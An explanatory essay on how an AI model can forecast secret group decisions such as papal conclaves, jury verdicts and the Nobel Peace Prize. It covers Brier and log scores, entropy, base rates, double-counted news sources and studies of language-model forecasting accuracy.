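# How AI systems should forecast the results of sealed deliberations

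## Sealed deliberations and how a forecast about them is scored

The question "Who will be the next pope?" is hard for an AI assistant to answer while the cardinals are locked in the Sistine Chapel. A papal election is a sealed deliberation, meaning a group decision whose members keep their discussion and votes secret until someone announces the result. Juries, many official committees and the bodies that award the Nobel Prizes work in much the same way. The public knows who votes and under what rules, and often a good deal about the candidates, but it cannot see the votes as they shift.

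An assistant can serve a user badly by confidently naming one man. Before the conclave of May 2025, *Complex totopapa* (Antonioni, Re Fiorentin and Valdano, 2025) used a language model to compare the cardinals' public positions, then simulated 10,000 conclaves for each setting of its voting model. Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's former secretary of state, came out ahead in the simulations and in much of the betting. The cardinals elected Robert Prevost, who became Leo XIV. His name was not among the 19 that the researchers had allowed in the first simulated ballot, although Catholic News Service's *Chicago native Cardinal Prevost elected pope, takes name Leo XIV* (2025) described him on the day of the election as the US cardinal mentioned most as a possible pope.

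An assistant that refuses to forecast a conclave and says only that nobody can know the result gives a true but nearly useless answer. It can still tell the user how many votes a winner needs, how many ballots the cardinals hold in a day, how long recent conclaves took, and that a dozen or more candidates have similar chances. A user who gets none of this will probably look at betting odds, with no help in reading them.

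### How the secrecy works

The voters in a conclave are the cardinals under eighty. There were 133 of them in 2025, according to *When cardinals strategize* (Crokidakis, 2025). A winner needs at least two thirds of those present and voting, and *Normas Nonnullas* (Benedict XVI, 2013) kept that threshold even for the late run-off between the two leading names. In 2025 it came to 89 votes, according to *Conclave* (2025), a report carried by the US bishops' conference (USCCB). The cardinals vote once on the first afternoon and up to four times a day after that. *Universi Dominici Gregis* (John Paul II, 1996) sets out most of the procedure. The electors give up letters, telephone calls, newspapers, radio and television until they have finished, and technicians search the chapel for recording devices. Every elector swears to keep the secret during and after the election. The staff also swear secrecy,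 and since Benedict's amendments, those who break their oath are automatically excommunicated. After the count, the ballots are burned along with any notes the cardinals took. One record of the voting survives, in a sealed envelope that nobody may open without a pope's permission. Leo XIV seems not to have changed these rules, since the Vatican's *Motu Proprio* page, which lists his decrees up to 22 November 2026, has no title about papal elections.

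An English criminal jury normally has twelve members. The judge first asks for a unanimous verdict and can later accept a majority of ten. Jurors take no special oath of silence because the criminal law already requires it. Under the section of the Juries Act 1974 headed *Offence: disclosing jury's deliberations*, anyone who intentionally reveals or solicits the jurors' opinions, arguments or votes risks up to two years in prison. Crown Prosecution Service guidance explains that the ban continues after the trial ends. Earlier law was also enforced. In *AG v Seckerson and Another* (2009), a jury had convicted a defendant by ten votes to two after about three days of deliberation, and the Attorney General then brought contempt proceedings over the alleged disclosure of votes and arguments to *The Times*. The jury announces its verdict in open court as soon as it returns. In the United States,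 by contrast, a conviction for a serious crime requires unanimity, and jurors can usually talk about their deliberations once the trial is over.

Closed committees differ in how they vote and what they disclose, so anyone forecasting a decision has to look up the rules of that particular committee. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has up to twelve voting members and decides by simple majority. Confidentiality rules bind members and staff, and officials stop commenting on policy in public for more than a week before each meeting. The committee announces its decision on the afternoon of the final day and names who voted for and against it. It publishes minutes three weeks later and full transcripts after about five years, while some other committees publish only the outcome.

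The Norwegian parliament elects the five people who vote on the Nobel Peace Prize, under the Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Special Regulations for the award of the Nobel Peace Prize* (1905). Political parties propose the members, and the membership reflects the balance of power in parliament, according to Fouche's *Explainer-How is the Nobel Peace Prize decided?* (2026). The five seek consensus and take a majority vote if they cannot reach it, according to AsiaOne's *How is the Nobel Peace Prize decided?* (2026). Their secretary joins the discussion but has no vote. The statutes of the Nobel Foundation forbid anyone to divulge the nominations or the opinions on them. Dissent is not recorded, and historians must wait at least 50 years for access. The Nobel Foundation's *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences* impose the same secrecy on the committees for the science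 prizes.

The people who nominate candidates are free to talk, however, and their announcements sound like evidence. The leaders of Cambodia, Israel and Pakistan said they had nominated Donald Trump for the 2026 prize. Nobody outside the committee could check that, and with 287 candidates, a nomination is weak evidence of how the five members will vote. On 9 October the committee gave the prize to Navi Pillay, a former judge of the International Criminal Court (CBS News, *Nobel Peace Prize 2026 awarded to Navanethem "Navi" Pillay*, 2026). Three days earlier Fouche had listed the court among the favourites, but not Pillay.

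### Undecided and unannounced results

White smoke rose from the Sistine Chapel at 6:07 p.m. on 8 May 2025, and a cardinal read out the new pope's name at 7:12, according to Catholic News Service. For a little over an hour, the question "Who will be the next pope?" already had an answer that every elector in the chapel knew. Before the last ballot, the question had no answer yet, and even the cardinals could only guess.

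Before a group decides, even the best-placed insider can reveal only how members have voted so far or how they intend to vote. Once the group has decided, somebody knows the result and could leak it. A sudden change in the betting between the decision and its announcement therefore deserves more attention than the same change before the decision.

The gap between a decision and its announcement varies widely. A jury's verdict stays private for minutes, while the Peace Prize decision may stay private for weeks. Kristian Berg Harpviken, the committee's secretary, put the decision in August or September, in remarks carried by AsiaOne. *The Nobel Year*, an undated page from the Nobel Peace Center, a museum, says the committee as a rule decides only at its last meeting before the October announcement. The two accounts are compatible if that meeting falls in September. If they conflict, Harpviken's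 is probably the better guide, because he attends the meetings.

### Probabilities, base rates and calibration

A forecast here assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. Naming Parolin is therefore not enough; the forecast must give a probability for every name on the list, such as 20% for Parolin and 12% for Tagle. The list also needs an entry for "someone else", because the cardinals may elect a man from outside their own ranks.

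Forecasters often start with the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. Suppose the user asks whether the cardinals will finish within five ballots. The conclaves of 2005, 2013 and 2025 took four, five and four ballots, so the base rate this century is three out of three. But the 1958 conclave took eleven, according to Crokidakis, and a forecaster who goes back that far gets a lower rate. Neither set of cases is simply the right one. With so few conclaves, the choice can change the estimate a lot, and a good forecaster would not treat three out of three as a 100% probability.

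A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that things they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. One conclave isn't enough to tell whether a forecaster is calibrated. Someone who gave Prevost 2% may have been, since events with a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and conclaves come years apart. After the election, Antonioni and colleagues acknowledged that their model rested on untested assumptions because they had no data to calibrate it against.

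A forecaster can also be calibrated and tell people almost nothing. Suppose 320 of 400 criminal trials end in conviction. One forecaster gives an 80% chance of conviction every time. Another studies the evidence and gives 95% in 300 of the trials, which end in 285 convictions, and 35% in the other 100, which end in 35. Both are exactly calibrated, but only the second forecaster's predictions are informative, meaning that they help people tell one trial from another. Similarly, giving each of 133 cardinals an equal chance at every conclave would be calibrated across the cardinals as a group, provided the winner always came from among them, but it wouldn't help anyone pick the winner.

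### Two ways to score a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and a result into a number. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, summed over the outcomes:

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. The log score uses only the probability p that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred:

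Log score = −log₂ p

Lower is better for both. (Some people use natural logarithms, which changes the unit and leaves the ranking alone.)

Suppose a trial can end in a conviction, an acquittal or no verdict, and a forecaster gives these outcomes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the jury acquits, the Brier score is (0.6 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.86, and the log score is −log₂ 0.3, or about 1.74. The table compares this forecast with an even split and with a much more confident forecast.

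| Conviction / acquittal / no verdict | Brier, if convicted | Log, if convicted | Brier, if acquitted | Log, if acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% | 0.67 | 1.58 | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 1.74 |
| 90% / 5% / 5% | 0.02 | 0.15 | 1.72 | 4.32 |

The bold forecaster does best if the jury convicts and very badly if it acquits. Whether the boldness was wise depends on the real chances, and here both rules have a useful property: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating exactly what they believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the outcomes really have chances qᵢ, then

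Expected Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² + Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

The forecaster cannot change the second sum. The first is zero when every pᵢ equals qᵢ and positive otherwise, so shading the numbers up or down worsens the score on average. Informative forecasts also score better under these rules. In the invented set of 400 trials, the forecaster who said 80% every time averages a Brier score of 0.32, and the one who studied the evidence averages 0.185, although both are equally well calibrated.

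A forecaster who gives the eventual winner a probability of zero gets an infinite log score but a Brier score of at most 2. This matters in practice for a conclave, because forecasters can easily work from a shortlist and forget everyone else. A refusal to forecast gets no score, because it gives no probabilities to compare with the result.

### How open a question is

Entropy measures how much uncertainty a spread of probabilities contains:

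Entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, because one yes-or-no question settles it. A choice among 133 equally likely candidates has an entropy of log₂ 133, about 7.06 bits, or roughly seven questions that each cut the field in half. The 287 candidates for the 2026 Peace Prize, if treated as equally likely, would give 8.16 bits. Entropy is also the average log score a forecaster would get by stating the true chances, so it is the best score anyone could expect without more evidence.

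A conclave can remain very open even when it has a favourite. If a forecast gives one cardinal 30% and splits the remaining 70% evenly among the other 132, its entropy is still about 5.81 bits, which is about as open as a contest among 56 equal candidates. News coverage of a "front-runner" can easily make the result seem more certain than that. Entropy only describes the probabilities someone has assigned, though. If the forecaster had no good reason to favour that cardinal, the forecast has lower entropy than one giving every cardinal an equal chance, but it doesn't reflect more knowledge.

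### Where the numbers come from

Prediction markets are a common source of probabilities for questions like these. People trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say one dollar, if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 30%. The match is approximate because fees and thin trading distort prices, and the candidates' combined prices may exceed a dollar. A price can also reflect attention more than knowledge. On the eve of the 2026 Peace Prize, Manenkov, Lewis and Dazio (2026), in *Nobel Peace Prize to be awarded in Norway*, reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had attracted attention in prediction markets, but the prize went to Pillay.

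The other source is the assistant itself. A language model produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece from likely continuations, and it produces a figure such as "30%" the same way. The number depends on the model's training, any reasoning it writes out first, and the text in its context, which may include a page of betting odds.

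## How to tell that a question has almost no public evidence behind it

The result of a secret vote can sometimes be forecast from public evidence. The Federal Open Market Committee votes in private, but outsiders can learn a lot from what officials say about interest rates in public until shortly before each meeting. The public has nothing comparable during a conclave, so the question of who will win is information-starved, meaning that public evidence barely helps to distinguish the possible outcomes. An assistant should try to recognise such a question before it estimates anything. Otherwise it may read forty articles about the candidates and become more confident without being better informed.

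### Four questions to ask in order

1. Does anyone know the answer yet?
2. Could the people who know it speak, and would they?
3. Would the public evidence look different if another outcome were true?
4. Does more searching bring in independent evidence, or the same few names again?

If somebody already knows the result, as the Peace Prize committee may for weeks before its announcement, others could find it out. During the early ballots of a conclave, there is no result yet, only voting intentions that can change.

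People who know a result may be unable or unwilling to speak. The cardinals have given up their phones, and an English juror who talks risks prison. An assistant can check whether each person quoted in a news article knows the result and is able and willing to share it. The leaders who announced that they had nominated Donald Trump were free to talk, but they did not know how the committee would vote. A leak (knowledge of the real result or votes that gets out before the announcement) has to start with someone who has that knowledge. If the assistant can't think of a plausible route from such a person to the article, it should treat the article as opinion.

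That still leaves the public evidence, and the assistant has to ask whether it favours one outcome over another. The likelihood ratio measures this:

Likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if A wins) / P(evidence, if A loses)

The new odds on an outcome are the old odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the outcome is coming divided by the chance of seeing it if it isn't. Suppose an assistant gives Parolin a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then finds many articles calling him the front-runner. Newspapers would very probably publish such articles about a Vatican secretary of state whether or not he was going to win. If the chance of seeing them is 90% when he wins and 85% when he loses, the ratio is 1.06 and his probability rises to 21%. Now suppose an interest rate rise also starts at 20%, and officials argue for a rise in public 80% of the time when one is coming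 and 10% of the time when it isn't. The ratio is 8, and the probability rises to 67%. All these figures are invented, and an assistant will rarely have good ones. It can still ask whether the same articles would appear if Parolin were about to lose, as they did before the conclave he lost.

Another useful test is whether a second search turns up anything new. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt for judging the quality of forecasting questions, and one criterion is that more research should be expected to change the forecast. A coin toss fails because there is only the base rate. A question about the future price of bitcoin does a little better because a forecaster can look up option prices, but more research after that should hardly matter. A conclave is similar. The rules, the list of electors and the record of past conclaves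 are worth looking up. If a second search then returns the same six names and no new first-hand source, a third probably won't help.

A question has almost no public evidence behind it only if the evidence that is public fails these last two tests. For example, testimony in open court may predict quite well whether a jury will convict or acquit, even though nobody outside the jury room sees a vote.

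### How much information the evidence carries

The four questions are a rough substitute for a calculation that an assistant can seldom do. If Y is the outcome and E is the evidence about this particular case, then

Information = H(Y) − H(Y given E)

H(Y) is the entropy of the result Y before anyone looks at the public evidence E. H(Y given E) is the entropy that remains afterwards, averaged over everything the evidence might have turned out to be. The averaging matters because a single piece of news, such as the withdrawal of a strong favourite, can make the result more uncertain. When a question has almost no public evidence behind it, the difference between the two entropies is close to zero.

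Even when a question has almost no public evidence behind it, one outcome can still be more likely than another. A base rate of 80%, as in the invented set of 400 trials, lowers the entropy of a two-way question from 1 bit to 0.72 bits before the forecaster knows anything about the specific case.

Suppose a committee must choose between two finalists, Ana and Ben, who start with equal chances, so H(Y) is 1 bit. A source who is right 65% of the time tells a reporter that Ana will win. The likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, and Ana's chance rises to 65%. The remaining entropy is 0.934 bits, so the source has provided 0.066 bits. Nine other outlets then rewrite the story. Given the first article, they would do this whether Ana or Ben was going to win, so each rewrite has a likelihood ratio of 1. Ana's chance stays at 65%, and the ten articles together provide 0.066 bits.

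An assistant that treated them as ten independent sources would multiply the odds by 1.86 ten times and give Ana a 99.8% chance. If her real chance is 65%, the expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.455 for a forecast of 65%, 0.50 for 50% and about 0.70 for 99.8%, so the assistant would have done better to ignore the news. Ten truly independent sources would provide about 0.47 bits of information on average, seven times as much as one.

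Many news stories are only partly independent, since ten reporters may have ten contacts who all heard the same gossip. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows that k sources whose errors are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation ρ are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten articles are worth about 1.8 independent reports, and a thousand just under 2.

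Some current models can do this arithmetic when they are told exactly how the reports depend on one another. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then weighed the reports almost perfectly, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies of one report as about 2.9 separate reports. But an assistant reading newspaper articles isn't told how they are correlated, so it has to work out where each claim came from and adjust its estimate accordingly.

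Those are separate abilities. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) found this using invented scenarios that stated the origin of every report. Repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 percentage points, having a second speaker pass it on moved them by 5.7, and a report with a separate origin moved them by 58.7. That is the right pattern, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol also responded strongly to a separate origin. Other cues had less effect than they should. Qwen3.8-27B could nearly always identify which of two sources had the better record, yet swapping their records did not change its choices at all.

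Spelling out the facts near the decision can help a model use them. When Zhang and colleagues restated the facts about each source for Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 point to 25.6. It rose to 64.4 when they organised those facts by source and added a rule for weighing them. The same treatment did not improve the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's use of source records, though that model did respond more to where reports came from. An assistant should probably write the origin of each claim beside its estimate, since this takes little effort.

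Unlabelled documents are harder. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four older or smaller models documents that opposed their initial answers, without naming the sources. Paraphrases of one document changed the answer in 70 to 77% of cases, while distinct documents did so in only 63 to 68%. But in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), most models strongly discounted exact repetitions. Both results could hold if models notice copied wording more easily than copied content. That would be a problem for an assistant reading the press, because outlets often rewrite each other's stories.

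### How models behave when the evidence is missing

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. The questions had short, open-ended answers, such as the name of a court, and most came with news passages. A second language model judged whether the passages mentioned the correct answer. The forecaster was right 86 to 94% of the time when the passages mentioned the answer and 26 to 33% of the time when they did not.

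This result suggests that if a search has missed the eventual winner altogether, the model is unlikely to supply the name from memory. It does not show that the news gave the results away, because the correct answer may have been one of several candidates in the passages. A press list of twenty possible popes that included Prevost, for example, would count as containing the answer but would hardly help anyone choose him. Questions whose answers appear in the news may also be easier to begin with.

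Sarfati and colleagues also found that a wide spread of probability in the forecaster's immediate answer is a warning sign. They had a larger version of the forecaster answer 302 questions immediately and measured how widely it spread its probability over possible answers. When it then reasoned at length, it got 56% of questions right in the third with the narrowest spread, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the third with the widest spread. Without the reasoning, it got 9% right in the widest third, so thinking for longer did little to make up for missing evidence.

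In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer questions on 400 reading-comprehension passages, showing it five different amounts of each passage, from nothing to the full text. The model answered each question ten times at each level. As it saw less of the passage, the entropy of its ten answers rose roughly in step with its errors. The share of answers that agreed with the most common one, which van Buuren calls confidence, fell too slowly to match the drop in accuracy. Among 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy fell to 5% while this share was still 52%. Van Buuren picked those questions partly because their answers varied without the passage, which favors entropy in this comparison, but the full set showed the same pattern.

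That kind of confidence differs from the percentage a model states, which has problems of its own. As Sarfati and colleagues increased the randomness in their forecaster's sampling, its answers to the same question disagreed increasingly, but its stated confidence stayed near 50%. It was right about 37% of the time. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that removing two thirds of the frames changed the model's confidence by less than 6%. An assistant therefore shouldn't rely on its own stated confidence to tell whether a question has almost no public evidence behind it.

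A better check is to ask a model the same question several times with the articles and several times without them, then compare the entropy of the two sets of answers. Van Buuren found that full passages removed about 80% of the entropy. The comparison resembles H(Y) − H(Y given E), but it measures uncertainty in the model's answers, not in the outcome itself, so ten articles that only rewrite rumours could also make the answers agree.

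Agreement among answers that a model gives without any articles proves little either. In 41 of van Buuren's 400 cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time when it had no passage. For example, it said "AFC" stood for the Asian Football Confederation, but the missing passage was about American football. A model that names the same cardinal ten times out of ten may likewise just be repeating the most familiar name.

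### Why a long news record can hide the gap

Reporters cover a conclave or a famous prize every day, whether or not anyone has learned anything new. Their articles about the candidates' careers, languages and allies can be accurate, fluent and on topic without containing any information about the votes. The amount of coverage depends mostly on public interest, so it can grow without any new evidence.

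Models can wrongly treat this coverage as evidence. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested small models on 500 yes-or-no questions, 15% of which resolved as yes. The average forecast was 20% with no retrieved articles and 46% with three to five. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, adding news search worsened the Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250 on a 0-to-1 scale. Forecasting 15% for every question would have scored 0.127.

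The articles helped the model rank likely events above unlikely ones slightly better, but it moved its probabilities too far. Its score improved to 0.222 when Lu and Zhang had it make a separate forecast from each article and took the median. They suspect that the model treats any article on the right topic as strong evidence. Sarfati and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added one invented, misleading article to each of 489 questions. On 81% of them, their forecaster accepted the false evidence and cited it.

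The effect of news also depends on the subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on 150 questions, 25 in each of six domains. Each model answered once without news and once with up to ten snippets published before the question's date. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in three of the domains, without and with news.

| Model | Entertainment | Technology | Finance |
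|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68 → 56 | 68 → 52 | 44 → 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 → 40 | 64 → 48 | 48 → 52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 → 44 | 72 → 64 | 40 → 68 |
| GPT-5 | 52 → 56 | 68 → 68 | 56 → 60 |

Each question is worth four points here, so the smaller changes mean little. GPT-5, the strongest of the four, did not lose accuracy in any of these domains.

Karkar and Chopra blame some of the losses on rumour. A model asked whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025 raised its probability from 12% to 42% after reading headlines about possible increases. They report that its answer flipped to yes, but the reasoning they print still ends in no. They also describe recency bias. After reading about record highs, a model raised its probability that the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 two days later from 34% to 54%, and the index fell short. However, one miss at 54% is weak evidence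 of a bias, and the rise may have been reasonable.

Later work also gives mixed results for search. In *TimeSeek* (2026), search helped forecasting agents on macroeconomics and sports, but was often neutral or harmful on politics, science and technology. *TimeSeek* suggests this may be because the important information in some fields is private. In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), web search made agents more overconfident, while tools that let them check their work by running code made them less so.

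### Mistakes in both directions

An assistant can also give up on the evidence too early. Falling back on the base rate makes forecasts less accurate when the evidence is good, as it did for the forecaster who gave every invented trial an 80% chance of conviction. Discounting repeated sources carries the same risk. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports under one source's name were independent, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities. If one newspaper runs three stories from three officials with separate knowledge, an assistant should count all three.

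One model's failure does not prove that public evidence is missing. On Lu and Zhang's questions, Qwen2.5-7B did worse than the base rate with or without news, but market prices scored 0.074, so somebody had useful evidence. Similarly, a wide spread in a model's answers shows only that this model cannot settle the question with the articles it has. Sarfati and colleagues suggest searching again for such questions, but they did not test this. An assistant should search at least one other kind of source, such as official records, the local-language press or the voters' own statements, before it decides that a question lacks public evidence.

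It can be hard for an assistant to notice that a question has almost no public evidence behind it, because a search still returns articles on the topic that it can cite for every step of its reasoning. To check, it can pick a less famous candidate and ask whether the same articles would exist if that person were about to win. Most conclave coverage would, so it provides little evidence about who will win.

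### Randomness and hidden facts

Suppose one person will toss a fair coin tomorrow, and another has already tossed one and covered it with a cup. Anyone who can't look under the cup should give heads a 50% chance in both cases. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge, which can in principle be reduced, from randomness in the event itself, which cannot. The probability is the same for both coins because it depends on what the forecaster knows, which is equally little about each.

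*Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) splits the expected log score into the entropy that remains given the available information and a penalty for using that information badly. A better model can reduce only the penalty, while reducing the entropy requires new information. That information already exists if a coin has landed under a cup, but not if the coin won't be tossed until tomorrow.

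This affects when the assistant should check again. Once the committee has chosen a Peace Prize winner, a leak is unlikely but possible, so checking again before the announcement makes sense. With a fair lottery, checking before the draw is pointless. A conclave between ballots mixes the two cases, because some electors are hiding settled intentions and others may not have decided.

The assistant can name in advance the news that would change its forecast and when that news might arrive. *CruxBench* (2026) tests models on a similar skill, identifying useful future information before the outcome is known. In a conclave, the next scheduled news is the smoke. Black smoke means nobody has reached two thirds of the vote, which should change the forecast of the conclave's length much more than the forecast of the winner.

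## Estimating when there are many candidates: conclaves and prizes

When the public evidence barely separates the candidates, an assistant can start by giving each of them the same chance. In the 2025 conclave, each of the 133 electors would get 1/133, or about 0.75%. Their real chances were almost certainly unequal, but an equal split avoids favouring anyone without a reason, and the assistant can adjust it when it finds evidence that separates the candidates.

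A forecaster can answer some questions by giving every elector an equal chance of winning. *Forecasting the Outcome of Closed-Door Decisions* (Vaughan Williams and Paton, 2014) reports that 28 of the 115 electors at the 2013 conclave were Italian, so an equal split gives a 24% chance of an Italian pope. The Associated Press reported that the bookmaker Paddy Power was offering odds of 1-1 on an Italian, which imply a chance of about 50%. A forecaster who agreed with those odds had to believe that each Italian elector was about three times as likely to win as each of the others. The cardinals elected Jorge Bergoglio, an Argentine, but one result can't show which estimate was better.

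The assistant has to choose whether to split the probability equally among regions or among electors. Vaughan Williams and Paton sort the 2013 electors into six regions. An equal split among regions gives South America 17%, while an equal split among electors gives it 11%. Electors are the more sensible unit, because the cardinals vote for a man, not a region.

### Moving weight to a shortlist

Suppose a newspaper publishes a list of 20 likely popes, all of them electors. The assistant could leave half of its weight on the equal split and divide the other half among the 20 names:

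Listed elector: 0.5/133 + 0.5/20 = 2.9%

Any other elector: 0.5/133 = 0.4%

The 20 names now have a combined 57.5% chance. The entropy has fallen only from 7.06 bits to about 6.4, the same uncertainty as in a contest among 83 equally likely candidates. An assistant can therefore take the newspaper quite seriously and still be very unsure who will win.

This method also limits the loss from a bad list, because every elector keeps at least half of an equal share of the probability. A winner from outside the list worsens the log score by one bit, from 7.06 with equal shares to 8.06, while a winner from the list improves it by 1.94 bits. The method therefore improves the average score if lists of this kind contain the winner more than about 34% of the time, compared with 15% for twenty names drawn at random.

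The weight on the list should therefore depend on how often similar lists have included the winner, and the data on that are poor. After the 2025 conclave, Silver, in *Why didn't anyone predict the American pope?*, found Robert Prevost on the lists in *Time*, the BBC and *The New York Times*, but not on those in *The Washington Post*, The Ringer and *USA Today*. Three out of six is weak support for a weight of one half, because the lists all concern the same conclave and journalists read one another, so they provide much less evidence than six separate tests would. Silver also thinks any initial preference for Pietro Parolin or Luis Antonio Tagle should have been weak, and that it hardened once the media began to call them front-runners.

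An assistant can treat patterns in past elections the same way. Before the 2013 conclave, an analysis in the *National Catholic Register*, which Vaughan Williams and Paton describe, concluded from trends in popes' ages that the next one would probably be between 60 and 70. That range included 47 of the 115 electors. Bergoglio was 76, so a forecaster who had ruled out everyone outside the range would have received an infinite penalty under the log score. Giving the 47 double weight would have left them with 1.2% each and everyone else with 0.6%, and the penalty when Bergoglio won would have been only half a bit larger than with equal shares. In 2025 the same adjustment would have helped, because Prevost was 69.

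### Someone who is not on the list

In a conclave, the assistant can list nearly everyone who might win. *In the Network of the Conclave* (Soda, Iorio and Rizzo, 2025) notes that the cardinals have very rarely chosen someone who was not taking part, but the conclave that opened in December 1521 chose Adrian of Utrecht, who was absent. A total probability of a fraction of a percent is probably enough for everyone not taking part.

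The Peace Prize needs a much larger share for "someone else". There were 287 candidates in 2026, so an equal split would give each 0.35%, but their names are secret and the assistant doesn't know who they are. Suppose a news agency names ten favourites, and the assistant guesses that such lists include the winner 30% of the time. Each favourite then gets 3%, and "someone else" gets 70%. If all ten are candidates, the other 277 share that 70%, at about 0.25% each. The winner, Navi Pillay, would have been one of them.

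When a user asks which of five people will win, an assistant can easily forget to include the chance that someone else will. If it makes the five chances add up to 100%, it rules out everyone else. It should first estimate the chance that one of the five will win, then divide that chance among them.

The entry also complicates scoring, because two forecasts are comparable only if they use the same list of outcomes. A forecast with 70% on "someone else" gets an excellent log score of 0.51 when Pillay wins, even if the forecaster never thought of her. A forecaster who named more people would have had less probability left for that entry and scored worse.

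### How favourites have done since 1978

RealClearReligion's *A Paradox for the Next Pope* (2020) repeats the old saying that "he who enters the conclave a pope leaves it a cardinal." The table shows how the favourites did in the last five conclaves. Most of the earlier odds come from Vaughan Williams and Paton, but Angelo Scola's come from the Associated Press. The 2025 figures come from Silver. The percentages are converted directly from the odds, so they include the bookmakers' margins.

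| Conclave | Favourite | Favourite's odds | Winner | Winner's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1978 | Sergio Pignedoli | 5 to 2 (29%) | Albino Luciani | unknown |
| October 1978 | nobody clear | unknown | Karol Wojtyła | unknown |
| 2005 | Joseph Ratzinger | 3 to 1 (25%) on the last day | Joseph Ratzinger | 12 to 1 (8%) at the opening |
| 2013 | Angelo Scola | 2 to 1 (33%) | Jorge Bergoglio | 25 to 1 or longer (4% or less) |
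| 2025 | Pietro Parolin | about 30% at most | Robert Prevost | 1 to 2% |

In October 1978 the Associated Press named nine of the most frequently mentioned candidates, and Wojtyła was not among them. According to The Southern Cross' *Electing a Pope* (2018), the priest and sociologist Andrew Greeley backed a computer analysis that wrongly picked Corrado Ursi of Naples. Sources differ widely on Bergoglio's odds in 2013. KPCC's *Betting on the next pope* (2013) gives a consensus of 25 to 1, The Ringer (2025) found 33 to 1 at an Irish bookmaker, and Silver mentions initial odds of 55 to 1.

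Ratzinger is the only favourite here who won, and he was not the favourite at first. He opened at 12 to 1 with Paddy Power, while William Hill, another bookmaker, had Francis Arinze as the favourite. By the last day, after three ballots, Ratzinger led on two of the three betting sites that CNN was following. Favourites therefore won once in five cases on the late odds and not at all on the early ones.

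Neither count is strong evidence of how often favourites win. If a favourite's true chance were 30% every time, the probability of exactly one win in five would be 36%. If it were 10%, the probability would be 33%, so one win favours the higher figure by only 1.1 to 1. The probabilities of no wins in five are 17% and 59%, which favours the lower figure by 3.5 to 1. The choice of when to read the 2005 odds affects this comparison more than the other four conclaves combined.

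The record does give some reason to put favourites above an equal share. Picking one elector at random before each of the five conclaves would have had about a 4% chance of producing exactly one correct pick. The old saying is right that favourites usually lose, as candidates with a 10 to 30% chance should, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a favourite is less likely to win than the average cardinal.

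Including earlier conclaves adds cases, but people disagree about how to classify them. Vaughan Williams and Paton report that bookmakers in Milan made Angelo Roncalli the 2 to 1 favourite in 1958, and he won. But they also quote an assessment from March 2013 that counted 1958 as a surprise. According to that assessment, conclaves since 1878 had alternated between favourites and surprises, and 2013 would bring another surprise, which it did. The same pattern then implied that a favourite would win in 2025. With so few elections, it is easy to find patterns like this by chance. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told CNN (2025) that he would expect conclave markets to be among the worst calibrated, because they get one result every decade or two.

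For the 2025 conclave, an assistant might have given Parolin 15%, divided 40% among 19 other prominent names (2.1% each) and left 45% for the remaining 113 electors (0.4% each). The 15% is a judgement, and 10% or 20% would be just as easy to defend. The entropy of this forecast is 6.2 bits.

### Models of the 2025 conclave

Several researchers tried to do better by modelling the cardinals themselves. The simulation by Antonioni and colleagues, which favoured Parolin, compared the cardinals' positions on LGBT people, Church governance, migration and poverty, and relations with other religions. In the first ballot, cardinals tended to choose someone with similar views from the starting list of 19. After that they could vote for any elector, with a probability proportional to

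[(1 − ω) × similarity to the candidate + ω × the candidate's recent votes from similar cardinals]^γ

Here ω sets how much the cardinals follow one another, and a γ above 1 exaggerates whatever differences exist.

Matteo Zuppi led instead of Parolin when only migration and poverty counted, and Stephen Brislin led when only Church governance did, so a forecaster also had to guess what the cardinals would care about. Running the simulation 10,000 times for each setting reduces the random error in a candidate's probability to half a percentage point or less, but it doesn't test whether cardinals vote as the simulation assumes.

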